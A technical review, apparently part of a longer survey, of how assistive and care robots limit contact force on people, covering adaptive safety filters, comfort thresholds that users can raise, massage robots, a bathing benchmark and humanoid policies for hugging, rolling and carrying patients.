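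In simulated bed bathing, this controller exceeded the limit for an average of 22.6 time steps, compared with 63.8 for a method that used only a learned model. Its standard deviation was 45.2, twice the average, so some runs were probably far worse than most. Madan and colleagues also tested the controller on a real robot with a 21 kg manikin. The robot succeeded in rolling the manikin onto its side in 12 of 20 attempts and exceeded the limit for an average of 104 time steps. A human expert steering the same arm by remote control succeeded every time but exceeded the limit for an average of 141 time steps.

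The planner updates about 12 times a second. At the stiffness ISO gives for the forearm, a robot arm pressing in at 1 cm per second would add about 33 N of contact force between two updates, unless the faster controller beneath the planner yielded first. Madan and colleagues state that the method offers no formal safety guarantee and describe it as one layer in a system that also needs emergency stops and safer hardware.

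### When people ask for more force

PrioriTouch has to accept requests for more force as well as less, because some starting thresholds are too low for washing and some people like a firm scrub. Each request for more force raises the threshold for that body part, and neither the paper nor its appendix mentions a maximum.

The appendix mentions a "safety force limit", but it is part of the simulated user that gives feedback during training. This user normally complains about the highest-priority body part. If the force on another part exceeds the limit, the user complains about that part instead. The limit affects which complaint the robot receives and does not cap the threshold or the force.

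Repeated small increases can raise a comfort threshold above the pain limit. The paper gives no step size, but if each request raised the threshold by 20 per cent, five requests would take the forearm from 35 N to 87 N, and a sixth would take it to 105 N. That is above the pain limit the designers used to calculate the original 35 N, so the 0.7 margin and the sensitivity ratio would no longer have any effect.

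The control formula is ambiguous about how a higher threshold affects the person. If the controller acts only on excess force, a higher threshold allows a firmer touch without causing one, so someone who asks for a harder scrub may notice no difference. If the controller also presses in when the force is too low, the person gets the harder scrub, but the threshold becomes a target and the robot will press until it reaches 105 N.

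There is a good case for letting people decide, because an adult who can feel the sponge and speak up can judge their own comfort better than a formula based on strangers' pain thresholds can predict it. But many people who need help with bathing have reduced sensation or difficulty speaking. The program can also misinterpret a remark. If it treats a request for less force as a request for more, the robot will press harder on someone who is already uncomfortable.

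A fixed force ceiling would be simple to add. The robot would use the learned threshold or the ceiling, whichever is lower, and feedback could not raise the ceiling. With a ceiling of 70 N on the forearm, a person who started at 35 N could still double the permitted force. A clinician could set a lower ceiling for a numb leg or fragile skin. Requests for less force would need no limit, because a mistake there would only make the wash weaker. The arm would also have to withdraw whenever any contact reached the ceiling, whatever the body part's rank. Otherwise the robot could exceed the ceiling on a low-ranked body part, as it can now exceed a comfort threshold.

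### Massage robots and their unpublished ceilings

Massage robots already let paying customers ask for more pressure. Aescape, a New York company, makes a table with two robot arms that massage a person lying face down, who can adjust the pressure on a screen during the massage. Aescape had 40 tables in use by March 2025 and expected to ship 400 more that year, according to Fortune (2025). ASME's *AI and Robotic Massage, Delivered On-Demand* reports that the company feeds customers' preferred pressures into a shared learning model, which it uses to personalize later massages.

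Aescape's representatives say that its robot also has a fixed limit. In Massage Therapy Journal's *Robot Massage and the Future of the Massage Therapy Profession* (2025), Eric Stephenson, a massage therapist answering on the company's behalf, describes a "governor" that limits pressure to prevent injuries and bruises. The company's founder, Eric Litman, told a reporter that the arms are too weak to hurt anyone. PrioriTouch lacks this arrangement, in which a learned preference operates below a limit that the customer can't raise. But neither man gives a figure in newtons, and Aescape's *Is It Safe to Get a Massage From a Robot?* describes the pressure control and the pause button without stating a maximum force. Outsiders therefore can't compare the limit with pain or injury data.

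The figure matters because some customers choose the maximum pressure. Mikhail (2024), in *I tried this company's 30-minute AI-powered robotic massage*, describes leaving the pressure at 100 per cent and finding it strong but not overpowering. The reviewer in Popular Science's *A robot tried to give me 'the world's most advanced massage'* also chose the strongest setting. For such customers, the ceiling determines the force and the learned preference hardly matters. The model can also learn from their choices only that they wanted at least the maximum.

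A second manufacturer, Capsix Robotics, uses a force-sensing medical arm for its iYU massage robot. MTD's *Medical Robotics Revolutionises Automated Wellness Treatments* (2026) says the robot continuously measures and corrects its contact force, but the article gives no maximum force either. Accurate force control keeps the robot close to the requested force, so it protects the person only if that force is safe.

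No single force ceiling could prevent pain for everyone and still allow a deep massage. The curves from Behrens and colleagues imply that, at the base of the spine, a quarter of people feel pain from slow pressing at 50 N or less, while another quarter feel none until about 110 N. A ceiling high enough for the second group would allow force that hurts the first. The ceiling can be set to prevent injury, but preventing pain below it depends on each customer's setting.

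## Safety filters that adapt to the user

A safety filter is the usual tool for enforcing, at every moment, a force limit that feedback can't raise. Users also have preferences about how the filter behaves. One person may want the robot to slow down long before it reaches the limit, while another may find such early braking tiresome. A designer can let the filter learn some of its settings from the user, provided that those settings neither change the limit nor stop the filter from enforcing it.

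### The boundary and the gain

Many filters solve a small optimization problem called a quadratic program at every control step. If u_req is the command that a policy or a person requests, the filter finds the command u that solves

minimize ‖u − u_req‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −γh.

The constraint is the control barrier function condition from the first section, with γh as its right-hand side. The filter returns the allowed command closest to the requested one.

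The function h sets the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and the gain γ sets how fast the robot may approach it. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that a larger gain lets the robot get closer to the boundary before the filter makes it brake.

For the wiping robot with a limit of 35 N, h = 35 − F. The table shows what three gains would allow if, as before, the sponge and skin push back with one newton per millimetre.

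| Gain γ (per second) | Fastest rise in force allowed at 30 N | Shortest time from 15 N to 34 N | Force if the person keeps leaning in at 10 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 N/s | 6.0 s | up to 55 N |
| 2 | 10 N/s | 1.5 s | up to 40 N |
| 10 | 50 N/s | 0.3 s | up to 36 N |

The force never passes 35 N with any of these gains if the person lies still, so the user could choose between them by feel. But the gain also affects safety when the person leans in, because a robot with a low gain slows down early but retreats slowly once the force is over the limit.

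A very high gain is also risky, because the force can exceed the limit between the filter's checks. Suppose the filter checks the force ten times a second and has a gain of 20. At 30 N, the filter allows the force to rise by 100 N per second, so the force can reach 40 N before the next check. A robot can therefore learn its gain from the user only within a range that engineers have tested against the filter's delays and the person's likely movements.

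### Learning the gains from preferred forces

In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) learn only the gains. The operator flies a drone with a stylus that pushes back on the hand when the drone gets too close to an obstacle. The limit is a distance rather than a contact force, and the force the operator feels is a warning.

The boundary is h = (distance to the obstacle) − (minimum clearance). A command changes the drone's acceleration, which affects the distance only after a delay, so the condition needs two gains:

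ḧ ≥ −k₁h − k₂ḣ.

The gain k₁ multiplies the remaining clearance, and k₂ multiplies the speed of approach. Suppose the drone is 2 m outside the boundary and approaching at 1 m/s. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, the right-hand side is zero, so the drone may hold its speed. With k₂ = 3, the right-hand side is 1, so the drone must brake at 1 m/s². The stylus force is proportional to the difference between the filter's command and the operator's, so an operator who holds the speed steady feels a push only in the second case.

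To teach the system, the operator first flies with standard gains, then watches a recording of the flight while the stylus replays its forces. At a few moments the operator makes the force stronger or weaker, without changing its direction. A Gaussian process estimates the desired force between these edits and returns it to the original force where no edit is nearby. An algorithm then searches for the gains whose forces come closest to the desired ones. The search is efficient because the algorithm can calculate how a small change in each gain would alter the quadratic program's solution.

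Zhang and Tron tested the method on 358 samples from one simulated flight.

| Gains | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.82 | 1.88 |
| One learned pair for all obstacles | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| Separate learned pairs for two kinds of obstacle | 0.69 | 1.45 |

One learned pair cut the squared error by 19 per cent and separate pairs by 23 per cent, so more than three-quarters of the error remained. Zhang and Tron attribute the rest to edits that varied from moment to moment, which a few fixed gains can't reproduce.

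Even these modest improvements may not carry over to another flight. The program fitted the gains to the same 358 samples used to calculate the errors. Neighbouring samples from one flight resemble each other, so they hold much less information than 358 independent samples would. The further drop from 1.51 to 1.45 came with twice as many adjustable parameters, which would usually improve the fit to the same data anyway. Without a user study, it is also unknown whether operators liked the new forces or flew more safely with them.

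### Does the boundary stay fixed?

The system does not learn the minimum clearance, so the boundary is formally unchanged. However, in this system the boundary only serves to warn the operator, because the filter's command drives the stylus, while the drone always follows the operator's own command. In a demonstration with a real drone, the operator asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a third. After learning, the stylus no longer warned the operator about the third obstacle.

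Zhang and Tron require both learned gains to be positive and below a maximum. Positive gains ensure that any swings in h die out, but h can still swing below zero first. A filter that used such gains to control the robot would prevent this only if the gains also satisfied k₂² ≥ 4k₁ and the robot did not start out approaching too fast.

For example, suppose k₁ = 4, k₂ = 1, and a drone starts at rest 2 m outside the boundary. If the operator pushes toward the obstacle as hard as the filter allows, the drone goes about 0.9 m past the boundary, even with a perfect model. With k₂ = 4, it would approach the boundary without crossing it. Learning only the gains can therefore weaken a limit even if its formula stays the same.

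In an earlier paper, *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) gave users more influence. They let people tune the robustness settings of a four-legged robot's safety filter, which determine how much the filter allows for measurement errors and disturbances. Users compared runs and labelled each one "safe" or "unsafe", and the algorithm chose what to try next using the same kind of optimistic rule as the exoskeleton trials. Cosner and colleagues accept that the algorithm may try unsafe settings, which they consider undesirable but not catastrophic. That may be reasonable for a robot walking around obstacles. But a robot that bathes someone needs an allowance for sensor error that matches its sensor's actual errors, and a user who has only felt runs with accurate readings can't judge how large that allowance should be.

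### Strict limits above ranked goals

The nearest allowed command isn't always the one that feels closest to what the person expected. When a patient holds a handle at the end of a robot arm during rehabilitation, for example, a small change in joint torques can noticeably change the force at the handle, while a larger change might only shift the robot's elbow. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each command into a part that affects the handle and a part that doesn't, and ranks the goals for each.

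Before any ranking, their controller removes every command that would break a strict limit. These limits cover joint positions, speeds, torques and collisions. The commands that remain form the set S₀. The controller then solves one quadratic program per priority level:

minimize ½‖Aₖu − bₖ‖² + ½ρₖδₖ² subject to Cₖu ≥ dₖ − δₖ, with u in Sₖ₋₁.

The first term measures how far the command is from a goal, such as the intended force at the handle. The slack δₖ is the amount by which the controller relaxes a soft limit at level k, and ρₖ sets the penalty for relaxing it. The controller cannot relax the strict limits for any goal. After each level, it keeps in Sₖ only the commands that preserve what that level achieved, so the ranking is as strict as in PrioriTouch.

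The cap on the arm's kinetic energy is a soft limit. Suppose the cap is 1 J and the intended handle force would take the arm to 1.4 J. If the handle force takes priority and the rest of the arm can't reduce its energy to compensate, the slack becomes 0.4 J and the arm exceeds the cap. If the cap takes priority, the arm stays at 1 J and the handle feels different from what was intended.

Tests on a Franka Panda arm showed this trade-off. One test simulated a person with a virtual force that rose and fell between −25 N and 25 N. When the intended handle behaviour ranked first, the arm maintained it but exceeded the energy cap. When the cap ranked first, the energy stayed within it. An ordinary single-level filter also kept the energy within the cap, but it changed the handle force substantially. Nobody held the handle in these tests, so they can't show which version a patient would prefer.

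Luo and colleagues make the energy cap soft because the right value is uncertain and depends on the person and the situation. This is a better reason to choose a cautious cap than to let the robot exceed it, particularly as the slack has no maximum. A designer could instead put a strict cap based on injury or pain data in S₀ and add a lower, soft cap for comfort. The user's preferences could then determine how the soft cap ranks against the feel of the handle.

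Adding strict limits also makes it more likely that no command satisfies them all, which would leave S₀ empty. In that case, Luo and colleagues suggest guiding the person away from the situation, for instance through a headset. A robot in contact with a patient would also need a fallback that doesn't depend on the patient's reaction.

### Limiting only the motion toward the person

A cap on total kinetic energy slows the robot even when it moves away from the person. In the handover study, the 0.30 J filter likewise capped the gripper's speed equally in every direction. Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, instead count only the energy of motion toward an expected contact:

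K_d⁺ = ½ · m_d · max(v_d, 0)².

d is the direction from the robot's hand to the person, v_d is the velocity along d, and m_d is the robot's effective mass along d. When the robot retreats, v_d is negative and K_d⁺ is zero. The filter uses h = K_max − K_d⁺, so it doesn't restrict retreat, and sideways motion doesn't count toward the energy budget.

This fits the spring model behind the ISO limits better than a total cap does, because the energy of approach compresses the tissue. With ISO's stiffness for the hand, a budget of 0.05 J corresponds to a peak force of about 87 N on a trapped hand, which is below the 140 N limit for lasting contact. For the face, the 65 N limit would require a budget of about 0.03 J.

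In a reaching test with a budget of 0.05 J, the arm's hand reached a peak speed of 0.61 m/s without a filter, 0.56 m/s with the directional filter and 0.14 m/s with a filter on total energy. Peak energy toward the expected contact was about 0.05 J with the directional filter and just under 0.01 J with the total-energy filter. Since energy grows with the square of speed, the directional filter let the robot approach the person a little over twice as fast, if the effective mass was similar, although the hand's peak speed was four times as high. Much of the remaining speed must have been in other directions.

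Moving freely in those directions is safe only if nobody is there. In this test, the arm's total kinetic energy reached about 1.56 J, roughly 31 times the budget. Zanella and colleagues set the direction in advance and note that a cap on total energy remains useful when the direction is unknown. In shared spaces, the robot would have to estimate where each nearby body part is and enforce a limit for each, and it isn't yet clear how often those limits would conflict.

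They also measured force during one contact with a soft object for each condition, using a budget of 0.25 J. The filter lowered the peak force from 13.4 N to 10.3 N, but the steady force was about 9 N with or without it. Like the 0.30 J filter, this one therefore needs a separate limit on sustained force.

### Spoken preferences and a separate safety controller

All of these filters sit below whatever system chooses the robot's actions, so preferences can also enter above them. Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Interaction*, let the user state a preference in words, such as a request to receive a screwdriver with its handle pointing toward them. A large language model turns the request into a sequence of skills and writes a short program for each skill. The program returns a score F between 0 and 1 for how well an action fits the preference. A second score, Q, estimates the probability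 that the robot can carry out the action. For a plan with H steps, the planner maximizes the product

F₁Q₁ × F₂Q₂ × … × F_H Q_H.

Earlier methods often add such scores, which lets a high score compensate for a very low one. In the following one-step example, adding the scores would favour a grasp that will probably fail.

| Way to grasp the screwdriver | Fit F | Feasibility Q | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
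| By the handle | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.095 |
| By the very tip | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.100 |
| By the shaft | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.275 |

Neither score measures safety. A separate controller supervises the chosen movement, and Thumm and colleagues describe it as provably safe and compliant with the ISO standards. Depending on its mode, the controller stops the robot before any contact, allows contact at low speed, or makes the arm yield when someone pushes it. A wrong preference score can therefore lead to an awkward handover, but it can't switch off the controller.

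The separation isn't complete, because the language model may also choose the controller's mode and one of several parameter sets. The sets for beginner, intermediate and expert users allow contact speeds of up to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20 m/s. This is safe if every option the model can choose is safe for every body part the robot might touch. In the spring model, an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg moving at 0.20 m/s produces about 77 N on a trapped body part as stiff as the hand or face. That is within ISO's limit for the hand but above its limit for the face.

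In the study with 18 people, participants chose their own parameter set after a demonstration, and none of the experiments tested the language model's choice of settings. Half the participants chose the intermediate set, half chose expert and nobody chose beginner. Sixteen had worked with robots before, so other users might be more cautious. Ninety-four per cent preferred the system to a planner that considered only task success.

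One of the paper's examples shows how a safety need can be treated as a comfort preference. If a user asks not to be hit by the screwdriver's tip, the system may choose a controller that stops before contact, or it may choose one that permits contact and rely on a preference score to keep the tip pointing away. In the second case, protection against the sharp tip depends on a program that a language model wrote moments earlier. If the tip did touch the user, even at a permitted speed, it could exceed the pressure limit because all the force would go through a tiny area.

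### What a filter costs

Safety filters can be unpleasant even when they work. A last-resort filter leaves the requested command alone until the last safe moment, then replaces it entirely with an emergency action. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with a smoother filter in a racing simulator with 83 drivers. The smoother filter chose the safe action closest to the driver's own and intervened more gradually. Drivers felt more comfortable and more in control with it, and it kept them at least as safe. The study concerned steering and braking, but a robot that suddenly jerks its sponge away would probably startle a person too.

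Interventions can also push a learned policy into situations it can't handle. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that a filter may intervene so often on an unsafe policy that the robot drifts far from its intended behaviour. If the policy was copied from demonstrations, the robot may then reach states that the demonstrations hardly covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, so that the robot can still finish after the filter forces it onto another path.

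The output a robot loses to safety limits is easier to measure. Parma and colleagues studied separation monitoring, in which a robot slows or stops to keep its distance from a worker. They simulated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds with three controllers, using the same recorded human movements for each. The standard module kept the robot on its path and limited its speed based on cautious assumptions about the person. The other two used the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and robot would get while the robot braked. One could leave the path freely, and the other could slow down and deviate only a little.

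| Controller | Laps | Waypoints reached | Equivalent full laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard module | 41 | 100% | 41 |
| Predictive filter, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.9% | 625 |
| Predictive filter, slows and stays near the path | 789 | 92.9% | 733 |

The last column multiplies laps by the share of waypoints reached. By that measure, the controller with fewer laps did more useful work than the one with 994. The 994-lap controller also swung into the worker's space while avoiding them.

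The table also does not compare the controllers at equal safety, because Parma and colleagues do not report how many violations each one had. In a real test of the controller that stays near the path, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the robot was still moving toward the person, because the robot could not brake quickly enough. Parma and colleagues also chose the gain with an automatic search that rewarded speed and penalized both tracking errors and safety violations, so the search could accept a few more violations in exchange for more speed. They suggest a larger minimum distance to allow for errors in estimating the person's movement, which would reduce the extra output.

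### Planning that anticipates the filter

A robot can avoid many filter interventions if its planner takes the filter into account. Suppose a bathing robot can wipe straight across the ribs in 10 seconds or take a 12-second route around them. The direct route has a 20 per cent chance of making the person flinch, which would trigger the filter and add 15 seconds. A planner that ignores the filter chooses the direct route, but one that accounts for it calculates an expected time of 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 13 seconds for that route and goes around.

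Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, developed this idea for cars. Their planner predicts several ways in which another driver might behave, then simulates its own plan for each, including any moment when the filter would take over. It minimizes the expected cost over these possible futures:

minimize E[Σ cost(xₖ, uₖ)] subject to uₖ = filter(xₖ, planned command).

The constraint makes the planner evaluate the command the car would actually carry out. In simulations that mostly used recorded human driving, this improved performance by at least 16 per cent on average over a planner that did not anticipate the filter. Adding a penalty for getting close to the other car was less effective at preventing unnecessary interventions. The real filter still checks every command, so a wrong prediction wastes time but does not remove the protection.

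*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains the policy with the same filter it will have in use, so the policy learns from the consequences of each intervention and avoids triggering unnecessary ones. This makes it harder to add personal gains later. If a user changes the gain that sets how early the filter acts, the policy must work with a filter it did not train with. Engineers would therefore need to train the policy across the whole range of gains that users may choose.

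Anticipating the safety filter doesn't correct a learned reward that favours too much force. It can even hide the error, because the robot settles smoothly at the limit without triggering an intervention that might alert someone.

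## Humanoids and general-purpose policies in contact with people

Many newer systems that touch people have no contact-force filter to catch forceful commands. Some are humanoids that learned to move in simulation, and others are general-purpose models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement. In both cases, how gentle the contact is depends mostly on what the policy learned in training.

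### A bathing benchmark that measures force

Tests of robot policies usually count completed tasks. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated bathing test that also records how hard the robot presses.

The simulated person has a jointed skeleton under soft tissue that dents, and the limbs move when the robot pushes them. To set the softness, the researchers pushed a real robot arm into the forearm and abdomen of a medical manikin, measured how far the surface gave way at each force, and adjusted the simulation to match. The upper arm reuses the forearm's settings. The simulated person is therefore about as soft as a manikin, which may differ from a human body.

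The seven tasks are touching, pushing and scrubbing the forearm, and touching and scrubbing the upper arm and the abdomen. Each method attempts every task 20 times, which makes 140 runs per method. It receives camera images and the robot's own position but no contact forces, so it can't ease off when it presses too hard.

After each run, a scoring program compares the peak force with a threshold of 35 N for the forearm and upper arm and 21 N for the abdomen. These thresholds are 35 per cent of the pain limits that Behrens and colleagues proposed. The program disqualifies any run that exceeds a threshold, but it does not stop the robot during the run.

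He and colleagues tested three methods. In the first, a scripted controller takes one picture, locates the body part and prepares a few candidate movements, and a language model picks one. VoxPoser uses language and vision models to build a 3D map of good and bad places for the robot's hand, then plans a path through it. π0.5 is a general-purpose model that produces movements directly from images and instructions. The researchers did not train it further for care.

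| | Scripted controller | VoxPoser | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 72.9% | 27.9% | 0.7% |
| Completed it on the right body part | 72.9% | 27.9% | 0% |
| Also stayed within the force gate | 56.4% | 27.9% | 0% |
| Median peak force | 19.5 N | 1.5 N | 15.4 N, on the wrong body part |

The scripted controller's drop came entirely from excess force. It touched the right region in all 102 of its successful runs, but in 23 of them it pressed harder than the gate allows. Including unsuccessful runs, it exceeded the gate 36 times. A run-time filter set at the same values could have limited the force in those runs, but it is unknown how many tasks the robot would then have completed.

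### How strict the gate should be

The size of the drop depends heavily on the 35 per cent factor, which He and colleagues call a representative conservative choice rather than a calibrated value. They recalculated the scripted controller's results for other factors.

| Gate as a share of the pain limit | Arm / abdomen | Successful runs within the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 / 12 N | 35.0% |
| 35% | 35 / 21 N | 56.4% |
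| 70% | 70 / 42 N | 71.4% |
| 100% | 100 / 60 N | 72.1% |

Of the 23 successful runs that failed the 35 per cent gate, 21 stayed below 70 per cent of the pain limit, and only one exceeded the limit. If the gate had used PrioriTouch's factor of 0.7, the controller's success rate would have fallen by less than two percentage points. The 35 per cent gate is still reasonable for bathing, because by the earlier estimates even 21 N on the abdomen would hurt more than a third of women.

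A force gate also misses some risks. In the push task, one of the person's joints typically ended at the limit of its range with both the scripted controller and VoxPoser. This result may overstate the danger, since a straight elbow may already be at its limit before the robot arrives.

### Gentle contact and missing contact

VoxPoser passed every force check partly because it did little. It reached the forearm in 57 of 60 runs but completed only 20 of those tasks. In 68 of its 101 failed runs, the robot made too little progress; for example, it did not slide the sponge far enough. He et al. suggest that such a planner should switch to a different goal after contact, such as a target sliding distance, instead of continuing to seek the lowest-cost position. Any robot can satisfy a force limit by barely touching the person, so a violation rate means little without the success rate.

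π0.5 made no contact at all in 106 runs and touched the wrong body part in 30. Even its one nominal success was on the wrong part. The version tested had learned from recordings of a robot arm of the same type, but not from care tasks. Most datasets for such models come from places with no people in them, as Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, point out. The result therefore shows that the model's existing skills did not transfer to bathing, but it doesn't show what the model could do after training on bathing.

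### Force in humanoid training

Researchers have begun to include contact force in humanoid training. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (Shibata, Amaya and colleagues, 2026) rewards a robot for keeping its touch within a comfortable range. The policy in *GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), developed for hugs and other close contact, takes the force limit as one of its inputs.

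Moving a patient takes far more force than a hug. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, Peiros et al., 2026) clamps the forces that its policy can apply when turning someone over. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri et al., 2026) covers carrying someone to a wheelchair, and its reward has no term for force on the person.

| Task | Contact force in training | Force limit outside the policy | What the system touched |
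|---|---|---|---|
| Hugs and greetings | Reward for 5 to 50 N | None described | People |
| Hugs with an adjustable limit | Limit of 5 to 15 N as an input, plus a penalty | None described | People and a mannequin |
| Rolling a patient | Penalty on force | Clamp at 200 N vertically and 300 N horizontally | Simulated bodies only |
| Carrying a person to a wheelchair | None | None on contact force; stops for motor torque, joint error and balance | A mannequin |

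### A reward for comfortable force

Shibata and colleagues taught a Unitree G1 humanoid to hug, shake hands, high-five, link arms and pat someone on the back from motion recordings of pairs of people. They first trained a teacher policy in simulation with complete data on the partner's movements. They then trained a student policy to copy the teacher using only a depth image and the robot's own motion readings.

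For each intended contact with force F, the teacher's force reward is

- exp(−0.5 × (5 − F)) below 5 N,
- 1 from 5 to 50 N, and
- exp(−0.05 × (F − 50)) above 50 N.

The reward falls to 0.37 at 70 N and to 0.08 at 100 N, where the robot gets the same reward as for applying no force. The reward for an intended contact never becomes negative, so 300 N scores practically the same as 150 N.

The reward weights weaken the force term further. It can add at most 0.5 points per step for a single contact, while putting the hand in the right place adds up to 5. The placement reward requires only about 1 N of contact and sets no upper limit on force. Pressing in the right place with 200 N therefore earns about 5 points from these two terms, compared with 5.5 for pressing with 30 N. An accidental contact of 100 N reduces the reward by only 0.25 points. Penalties on motor torque and rewards for following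 the recorded movement probably discourage hard pushing too, but none of them sets a force limit.

The designers chose the "comfortable" range themselves, and it is the same for every person and body part. Its upper end is above 43 N, the average force at which volunteers began to feel pain when Behrens and colleagues pressed slowly on the abdomen.

The student policy doesn't train on the force reward and has no force sensor, so how gentle it is depends on how accurately it imitates the teacher. Its imitation is imprecise. On the training motions, the student achieved 75 per cent of the teacher's rate of intended contacts, even when any position within 30 cm of the target counted as contact.

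On the real robot, the student policies succeeded in 31 of 50 trials with a person, including 8 of 10 hugs and 5 of 10 handshakes. A handshake or high-five counted as a success if the robot's hand came within about 15 cm of the partner's, so some successes may have involved no touch. Shibata and colleagues report no contact forces from these trials and no experiment that removes only the force reward, so it is unclear whether the robot stayed within the range or whether the reward made it gentler. They leave to future work how the robot should respond safely when a partner pulls away during contact.

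### A force limit as an input

A fixed range can't suit both a light handshake and a firm supporting arm. Lu and colleagues train a single policy, also for the G1, that accepts a different limit for each task.

The policy learns to imitate a simple model in which virtual springs pull the robot's hands, elbows and shoulders toward their planned positions. The pull on each point is

f = K_p × (planned position − actual position) + K_d × (planned velocity − actual velocity),

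where K_p is the stiffness of the spring and K_d its damping. If a person's body blocks the arm, the gap grows and so does the force. The model therefore caps the pull at a limit τ:

f_limited = min(1, τ / ‖f‖) × f.

Suppose the stiffness is 200 N/m and someone holds the robot's hand still, 20 cm from its target position. The spring would pull with 40 N, but with τ = 10 N the cap scales this down to 10 N. During training, τ changes every five seconds to a value between 5 and 15 N, and the policy receives the current value, so a user can set τ on the finished robot.

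Another program could learn which value each person finds comfortable and pass it to the policy, without retraining the robot. Engineers would have to keep that value between 5 and 15 N, because the policy has trained only with values in that range.

However, the cap applies to the model that the policy imitates, not to the motors. The policy sends joint positions to ordinary motor controllers 50 times a second, and nothing checks whether the resulting force is below τ. Training does include a penalty for exceeding the limit, but it starts only when the force is 10 N above τ and doesn't increase with the excess. With a limit of 5 N, the penalty begins at 15 N and is the same for 16 N as for 100 N. The policy therefore has to learn finer force control from the rewards for matching the model's positions and forces.

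The new policy appears to keep to its force setting fairly well. When Lu and colleagues pushed the robot's wrist with a force gauge, two comparison policies resisted with peak forces of 24.6 N and 51.1 N. The new policy, which can be set between 5 and 15 N, yielded at around 10 N in different postures when set to that force. They also report occasional overshoots of 1 to 3 N on the real robot. A 3 N overshoot is small in absolute terms, but it is 60 per cent of the lowest setting.

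The limit applies separately to each of six points on the arms, so a setting of 10 N allows a total force of up to 60 N in a hug.

There is no pressure limit either. Lu and colleagues calculate that 15 N on a contact of 0.25 cm² gives 60 N/cm², below the ISO values for the chest and back. But the ISO pressures may be too high, and Behrens and colleagues proposed only 50 N/cm² for slow pressing on the abdomen, so a hard edge could hurt at the highest setting. Over 16 cm², a more typical contact area for a hug, the pressure is less than 1 N/cm², which is within the range that people found comfortable in studies of hugs and rehabilitation robots.

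The robot hugged participants of different heights and builds, and the researchers describe the hugs as comfortable. However, they measured hugging forces only on a mannequin and report no ratings from the participants.

### Rolling a patient without twisting the spine

A limit of 15 N would be too low for turning over an unconscious person. Williams and colleagues studied the log roll, in which a rescuer turns someone from front to back while keeping the shoulders and hips in line to protect the spine.

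Their policy picks two places on the body and adjusts the push at each by up to 5 N per time step. The simulator applies these forces directly to the body, without a robot arm, and clamps them at 200 N vertically and 300 N horizontally, whatever the policy outputs. This limit is hard but loose, since a push at both maximum values comes to about 360 N at a single point. The paper gives no pain or injury data for either value. Even 200 N is twice the pain limit that Behrens and colleagues proposed for slow pressing on the shoulder muscle, although a broad grip would spread the load.

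The greater danger is to the spine. Williams and colleagues allow it to twist by up to 10 degrees, a limit they chose themselves because the medical literature doesn't define a safe amount. They use this limit to judge whether a roll was safe, but training only penalizes spinal movement, and nothing stops a roll from twisting the spine further.

| Policy | Completed rolls | Completed safely | Peak force | Largest twist |
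|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.3% | 70.2% | 227 N | 11.7° |
| Without the spine penalty | 59.1% | 0% | 176 N | 25.0° |
| Constant strong push | 79.7% | 0% | 360 N | 27.4° |

With the full method, about 15 per cent of all runs turned the person over but failed a safety criterion. Removing the spine penalty lowered the peak force by almost a quarter but more than doubled the largest twist of the spine. A robot can therefore be more dangerous even when it pushes less hard, and a tighter force clamp would not have protected the spine. A run-time filter could enforce the 10-degree limit, but it would have to estimate the twist of a real patient's spine, which is much harder than measuring a force.

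A penalty can also fail because the robot has little control over what is being penalized. Penalizing the movement of a joint marked as injured reduced that movement by at most 7 per cent in intact bodies, because the limbs swing freely during the roll.

All five test bodies are simulated, with proportions based on measurements of people, although the abstract describes them as "real human models". Williams and colleagues state that trials with people would first require formal safety guarantees.

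### Carrying a person to a wheelchair

Miller and colleagues trained AIREC, a humanoid on wheels, to lift a person from a bed and lower them into a wheelchair. Their first problem was that, with an ordinary reward for moving the person closer to the wheelchair, some policies threw the simulated person and one carried them upside down by the ankles. This reward was written by hand, so optimization can produce dangerous behavior even when the reward isn't learned from people's choices.

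The researchers solved the problem by multiplying the reward for transport by a gate:

gate = 1 / (1 + exp((d − 0.3) / k)).

Here d is the largest distance, in metres, between the robot's hands or forearms and the points on the person's body that they should support, and k sets how sharply the gate closes. The robot gets nearly the full transport reward when every hand and forearm is close to its support point, half when d is 30 cm, and almost none when d is much larger, so it no longer gets a high reward for throwing the person. With this gate, all five training runs produced a similar way of carrying.

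The gate rewards closeness but doesn't discourage squeezing. To imitate spasms, Miller and colleagues applied random pushes of 300 to 500 N to the simulated person's chest, and the policy learned to hold the person more tightly against the robot's body. A secure hold helps prevent a fall, but without a penalty on contact force, nothing in training keeps the grip comfortable. The researchers do not report how hard the robot pressed.

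Something similar happened with the wheelchair. The simulated chair could not move, so the policy learned to push hard against it while placing the person, which would have tipped a real chair. The researchers enlarged the chair's collision shape in the simulator, and the robot learned to keep clear of it.

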